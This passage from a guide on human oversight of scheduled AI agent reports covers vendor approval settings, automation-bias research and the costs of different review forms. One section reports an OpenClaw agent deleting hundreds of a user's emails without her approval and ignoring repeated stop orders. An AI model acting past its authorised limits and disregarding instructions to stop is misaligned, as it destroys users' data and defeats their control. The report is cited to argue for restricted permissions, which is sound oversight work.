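When a single price is doubtful, it is usually better to leave a marked gap in its place. The program has to remove the price before the model writes the summary, or the text may still include a 22 percent rise based on it. The program also has to leave the price out of any average and state that the average covers nine materials instead of ten. Readers may fill the gap with yesterday's price, which could be out of date.

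The gap does the most harm when the flagged price is correct. On the day of the record 498, the team would get nine ordinary prices and a blank in place of the most important one. The email could give the reason, such as "outside the usual range", and link to the supplier's page so that readers can look up the price before ordering. Printing the 498 with a warning would be more convenient, but some readers would use the number and ignore the warning, as most of the models in Dip and colleagues' experiment did.

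A person can settle some cases that a range check can't, for example by phoning the supplier to ask whether the price really is 498. This takes time, and at 7 a.m. there may be nobody to ask. If the workflow waits for an answer, one doubtful price delays the other nine. The team could set a deadline of 7:30. If nobody has answered by then, the report goes out with the price marked as missing, and a correction follows once someone has checked it.

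## Human approval and later review

A person who reads the email before it goes out can notice errors that no program checks for, such as a price that wrongly includes tax. The product's approval rules determine whether anyone has the chance to do this, and how often earlier reports were right affects whether they take it.

### When products ask before sending

ChatGPT treats a report for the user differently from an email to other people. It keeps a task's result in the user's own account and can announce it by push notification or email. Sending a message through a connected app such as Gmail is an action in another service, and OpenAI warns that such an action may require approval, in which case the task pauses until the user has reviewed it. A manager who schedules the price report for personal use would get it without having to approve anything, but the task may pause for the manager's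 approval if ChatGPT has to email the report to five colleagues.

The permission settings for connected apps affect how often this happens. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from asking before every read to performing all supported actions without asking. The intermediate settings let ChatGPT read without asking, or read and take low-risk actions. OpenAI lists sending an email among the actions that may need extra review. Members of a company workspace also don't get an "Always allow" button when asked for approval, so a purchasing team with a company account may be unable to authorise its daily email in advance.

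Mistral's agent normally asks before sending an email too, but users can authorise this in advance so that a scheduled task can finish unattended. Mistral still advises read-only prompts for unattended runs. According to its *Safety and approvals*, users give permission separately for each function of a connected app. The team may want to authorise only one daily report to five people, but allowing the agent to send email could let it send other emails as well. Mistral also warns that the stop button may not halt an action that has already reached the other service.

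Google says in *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* that Gemini Spark should ask for confirmation before it sends messages. But Google cautions that users may not be able to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline. Anthropic explains that when users set up a scheduled task manually in Claude Cowork, they choose an approval mode along with the time and instructions.

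Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for monitoring cloud systems, has the opposite default. Microsoft's *Create and Edit Scheduled Tasks* lists "Autonomous" as the default for a scheduled task, which means the agent acts without approval. Customers can choose "Review" instead, but Microsoft's *Run Modes* explains that this mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, such as restarting a service. Emails go out without approval in both modes unless the customer sets a separate policy for the email tool or adds a hook, a piece of code that runs before or after a tool call.

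### The instruction that Summer Yue's agent lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved, but it began deleting emails anyway. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what it was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 she ordered it to stop, according to Willison's description of a screenshot. The agent carried on, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and ended all its processes.

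Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reproduces a later message in which the agent reported trashing and archiving hundreds of emails.

Yue attributed the failure to compaction. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the software replaces older parts with a shorter version. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and her instruction was lost in the process. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, which she said had made her overconfident. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she might have missed something. Compaction is her best explanation, but other instructions may also have contributed.

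Yue's checkpoint was only an instruction in the conversation telling the agent to wait, and the agent had permission to delete emails the whole time. A software permission is instead a setting stored outside the conversation, which the program that carries out the agent's commands checks. If the setting requires approval, the command doesn't run until a person agrees. If the connection to Yue's mailbox had been read-only, the agent could have listed emails but not deleted them, even after losing the instruction.

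After the incident, the agent saved a rule in its memory file that it must show its plan and get approval before acting. The rule is now less likely to be lost in a long conversation, but it still works only if the model follows it. OpenAI's sample schedule for meeting briefs, which includes an instruction not to send messages or change events, has the same weakness unless the agent's permissions also block those actions. The purchasing team should use both an instruction and restricted permissions, because the permissions limit the damage if the agent doesn't follow the instruction.

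### How well people check automated work

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. In a 1999 study cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

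A later experiment with mammograms shows how large the effect can be among professionals. In the study, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The AI product was invented and its error rate was high, so the result measures how people respond to wrong advice, not how often real products mislead them.

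*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to reviewing an agent's report. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that an automatic check caught in two, and had an error that the check missed in two. Participants were told that the check covered only basic functions. Before handing in the result, they could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

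They resolved only 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent errors with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures (79 percent), they still rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's assurance that a report looks fine is therefore weak evidence that the report is correct.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference must be time spent repairing the code. Knowledge of the subject also helped. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent errors and advanced programmers 57 percent, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Someone who knows the suppliers and their usual terms would probably review the price report better than someone who is merely used to AI tools.

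Reviewers may also let an error through because correcting it takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions for labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favorably.

### When nearly every report is right

Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One said they checked the system's work at first but stopped thinking about it once it seemed to be doing a good job. This is partly reasonable, since close reading takes time and a good record is evidence of quality. But a reviewer who no longer reads closely gets no new evidence about whether the work is still good.

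The experiment suggests that a visible failure restores attention only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the exact rates mean little, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. If the purchasing team finds a wrong price on Monday, its reviewer will probably read Tuesday's email carefully but may give Thursday's no more attention than usual.

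People miss a larger share of the items they are looking for, such as errors in a report, when those items are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or harmless. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1 percent of those images on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. Miss rates fell as cancerous cells became more common.

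Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this. If each of three people independently finds an error with probability *p*, a majority of them finds it with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

This is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. At the students' rate of 48.9 percent, a majority of three would find 48.4 percent. The purchasing team could avoid the problem by letting a single objection stop the email, but this would cause more false alarms.

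People who get many confirmation prompts start approving them without reading, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Perplexity and Anthropic named it as a central weakness in submissions to the US government. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users chose to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Approving one email a day is much less work, but a prompt that shows only the recipients and the subject line would be just as uninformative.

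### Keeping reviewers attentive

One remedy is to show reviewers more errors than they would normally see. Epping and colleagues tested this on a commercial platform where people label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20 percent showed cancerous cells. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, used them to give participants feedback, and varied the share that showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer cancerous cells when that share was 50 percent than when it was 20 percent. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses.

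The purchasing team could do something similar by mixing old reports with planted errors into the reviewer's queue and identifying them afterward. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests to check whether human approval works, and recommends blocking the action so that a planted error can't cause harm. It also recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If someone approves 250 reports in five seconds each and never changes one, the workflow is unattended in practice, even if its settings require approval.

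Feedback on real misses may help as well. Halfway through their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their first three solutions had done. Participants then resolved 51 percent of silent errors, up from 28 percent. Everyone got this feedback, so practice could account for some of the gain.

Reviewers can also form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a randomized experiment with trainee teachers that supports this practice for classroom decisions. For the price report, the reviewer could open two of the five suppliers' pages, write down the pre-tax prices, and only then read the email. This would expose the taxed price of 495 more reliably than reading a fluent paragraph about it.

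*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps, instead of only at the end, cut task completion time by 13.5 percent. 81 percent of participants preferred checking this way. Catching a mistake early saves work because later steps don't build on it. The purchasing team's reviewer could approve a table of ten prices, each next to the matching line from the saved page, before the agent calculates changes and writes the summary.

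### One-day errors and lasting faults

How much review is worthwhile depends on what kind of errors the workflow makes. Suppose the report contains ten figures, and each is wrong on 1 percent of days, independently of the others and of the day before. The chance that a report contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096,

or 9.6 percent. After holidays the team gets about 250 reports a year, so about 24 of them will be wrong. That is close to the proportion of cancerous cells at which the students missed half. Each of these errors disappears the next day, so only a check before sending can keep it out of the inbox.

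Suppose instead that the figures are right except when something breaks, which happens twice a year. For example, a changed page layout might make the agent pick up the taxed price every day. If someone finds each fault after one run, 2 reports a year are wrong. If each fault lasts for thirty runs, 60 are wrong, two and a half times as many as the random errors caused. The number of wrong reports from lasting faults is the number of faults multiplied by the number of runs before discovery, so even a check after sending can prevent most of the harm.

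Wu's eight-week record contains many lasting faults. A person using the assistant discovered about 70 percent of the incidents, so the recipients of a report are also its reviewers. They need a monitored address for complaints.

### Four forms of review

The team could require approval of every report, require it only for reports that an automatic check has flagged, review a sample after sending, or let the agent write drafts that only a person can send. The table compares these for the 24 reports with one-day errors. The numbers are invented, but they show what the choice depends on:

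- Someone who reads a whole report for ten minutes notices 40 percent of errors, about the same share as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.
- Automatic checks flag 12 of the 24 wrong reports and 59 good ones. A person who spends ten minutes on a flagged report recognizes 80 percent of the real errors.
- In the sampled review, someone spends half an hour every Friday comparing all ten prices in that day's report with the sources and finds 90 percent of errors.
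- Finishing and sending a draft takes 15 minutes, and the person notices as many errors as someone who approves the report.

| Form of review | Delay | Labour per year | Wrong reports sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every report | Every day, until someone approves | 42 hours | 14 |
| Approval of exceptions | On about 71 days | 12 hours | 14 |
| Sampled review | None | 25 hours | 24, of which the team corrects 4 afterward |
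| Draft only | Every day, until someone sends it | 63 hours | 14 |

Under these assumptions, requiring approval only for exceptions prevents as many wrong reports as requiring it for everything, with less than a third of the work. The *Singapore Consensus* summarizes a submission to the US government in which Microsoft argued for a similar policy, with agents referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

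But the two methods miss different errors. The automatic checks will miss an old price every time if it is within the normal range, and nobody will find it unless someone looks at unflagged reports. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food assistance program, compared two approaches: reviewing only the cases an AI had flagged, and reviewing those cases while also giving the rest an ordinary review. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, the first approach succeeded in 21 jurisdictions and the second in 27.

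The sampled review can't stop a one-day error, which is why it looks weak in the table, but it does much better against lasting faults. If a fault is equally likely to begin on any weekday, an average of three wrong reports go out by the end of the first Friday review. Allowing for the 10 percent of errors that each review misses, two faults a year would lead to about 7 wrong reports, compared with 60 if each fault lasted thirty runs. The team could therefore combine approval of exceptions with the Friday check for 37 hours of work a year, which is still less than reading every report would take.

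Reviewers should also be able to edit a report, not only accept or refuse it. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers both a simple confirmation and an option to change an action's details before it goes ahead. A similar option would let a reviewer who doubts one of ten prices blank it out and send the other nine.

Draft-only operation takes the most work, and it stops when the responsible person goes on holiday. It makes sense when a mistaken email could do serious harm, for example if the agent also reads confidential contracts.

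### The case for sending without approval

Many reports can be emailed without approval. In the invented example, approving every report takes 42 hours a year and stops about ten wrong ones, or roughly four hours of work for each. That is too long if a wrong report usually causes the team ten minutes of confusion, but worthwhile if it could lead to a mistaken order worth 20,000 dollars. Approval also delays reports, and a 7 a.m. price report held until 10 a.m. may arrive after the decisions it was meant to inform.

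An email can't be unsent, but the team can often still prevent or reverse its effects. It may therefore be best to have a person check the price before an order is placed, rather than check the report before it is emailed. A buyer who confirms the price with the supplier before committing money will catch a wrong figure for the one material being ordered, and nobody has to verify the other nine. This works only if buyers do it. It also doesn't help when the report leaves out a price cut, because no order is placed that would prompt a check, and a correction that arrives after the offer has ended is useless.

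Reports sent outside the company need more caution. Customers can't easily tell how the figures were produced, and they may forward them or rely on them without asking anyone. Sending a report without review is easiest to justify for a private news digest that only its owner reads.

Microsoft recommends autonomous operation for daily health checks and for cost and usage reports. More generally, it suggests starting in Review mode, watching the agent for two to four weeks, and switching to autonomous operation wherever the user always approves. This is a sensible way to find frequent errors, but it can easily miss rare ones. If lasting faults begin at random about twice a year, there is about an 86 percent chance that none will begin during a four-week trial. Constant approval could also mean that the reviewer stopped reading what they were approving.

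The companies leave responsibility for accuracy largely with the user. Google writes that Gemini Spark's safeguards aren't intended to replace active supervision. Under Mistral's checklist for sharing a result, users check that the facts and numbers match the source and that they have read anything meant for a customer or teammate from beginning to end. When a report goes to a team of five, each person may assume that someone else has done these checks. One named person should do the Friday review, receive complaints and send corrections, and a second should take over during holidays.

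### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act, as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describes as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

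The article doesn't require a person to approve every output. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in its third annex were to start on August 2, 2026, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws on August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company with a high-risk system would need to check which date is now in force.

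An ordinary morning digest would usually fall outside Article 14 because summarizing news or metal prices is not one of the listed high-risk uses, which cover areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring, essential services and law enforcement. Coverage depends on the system's purpose, not on whether it runs on a schedule or sends email. If the purchasing team's company had a similar agent rank job applicants every night and email the list to a manager at 7 a.m., that agent would probably count as high-risk.
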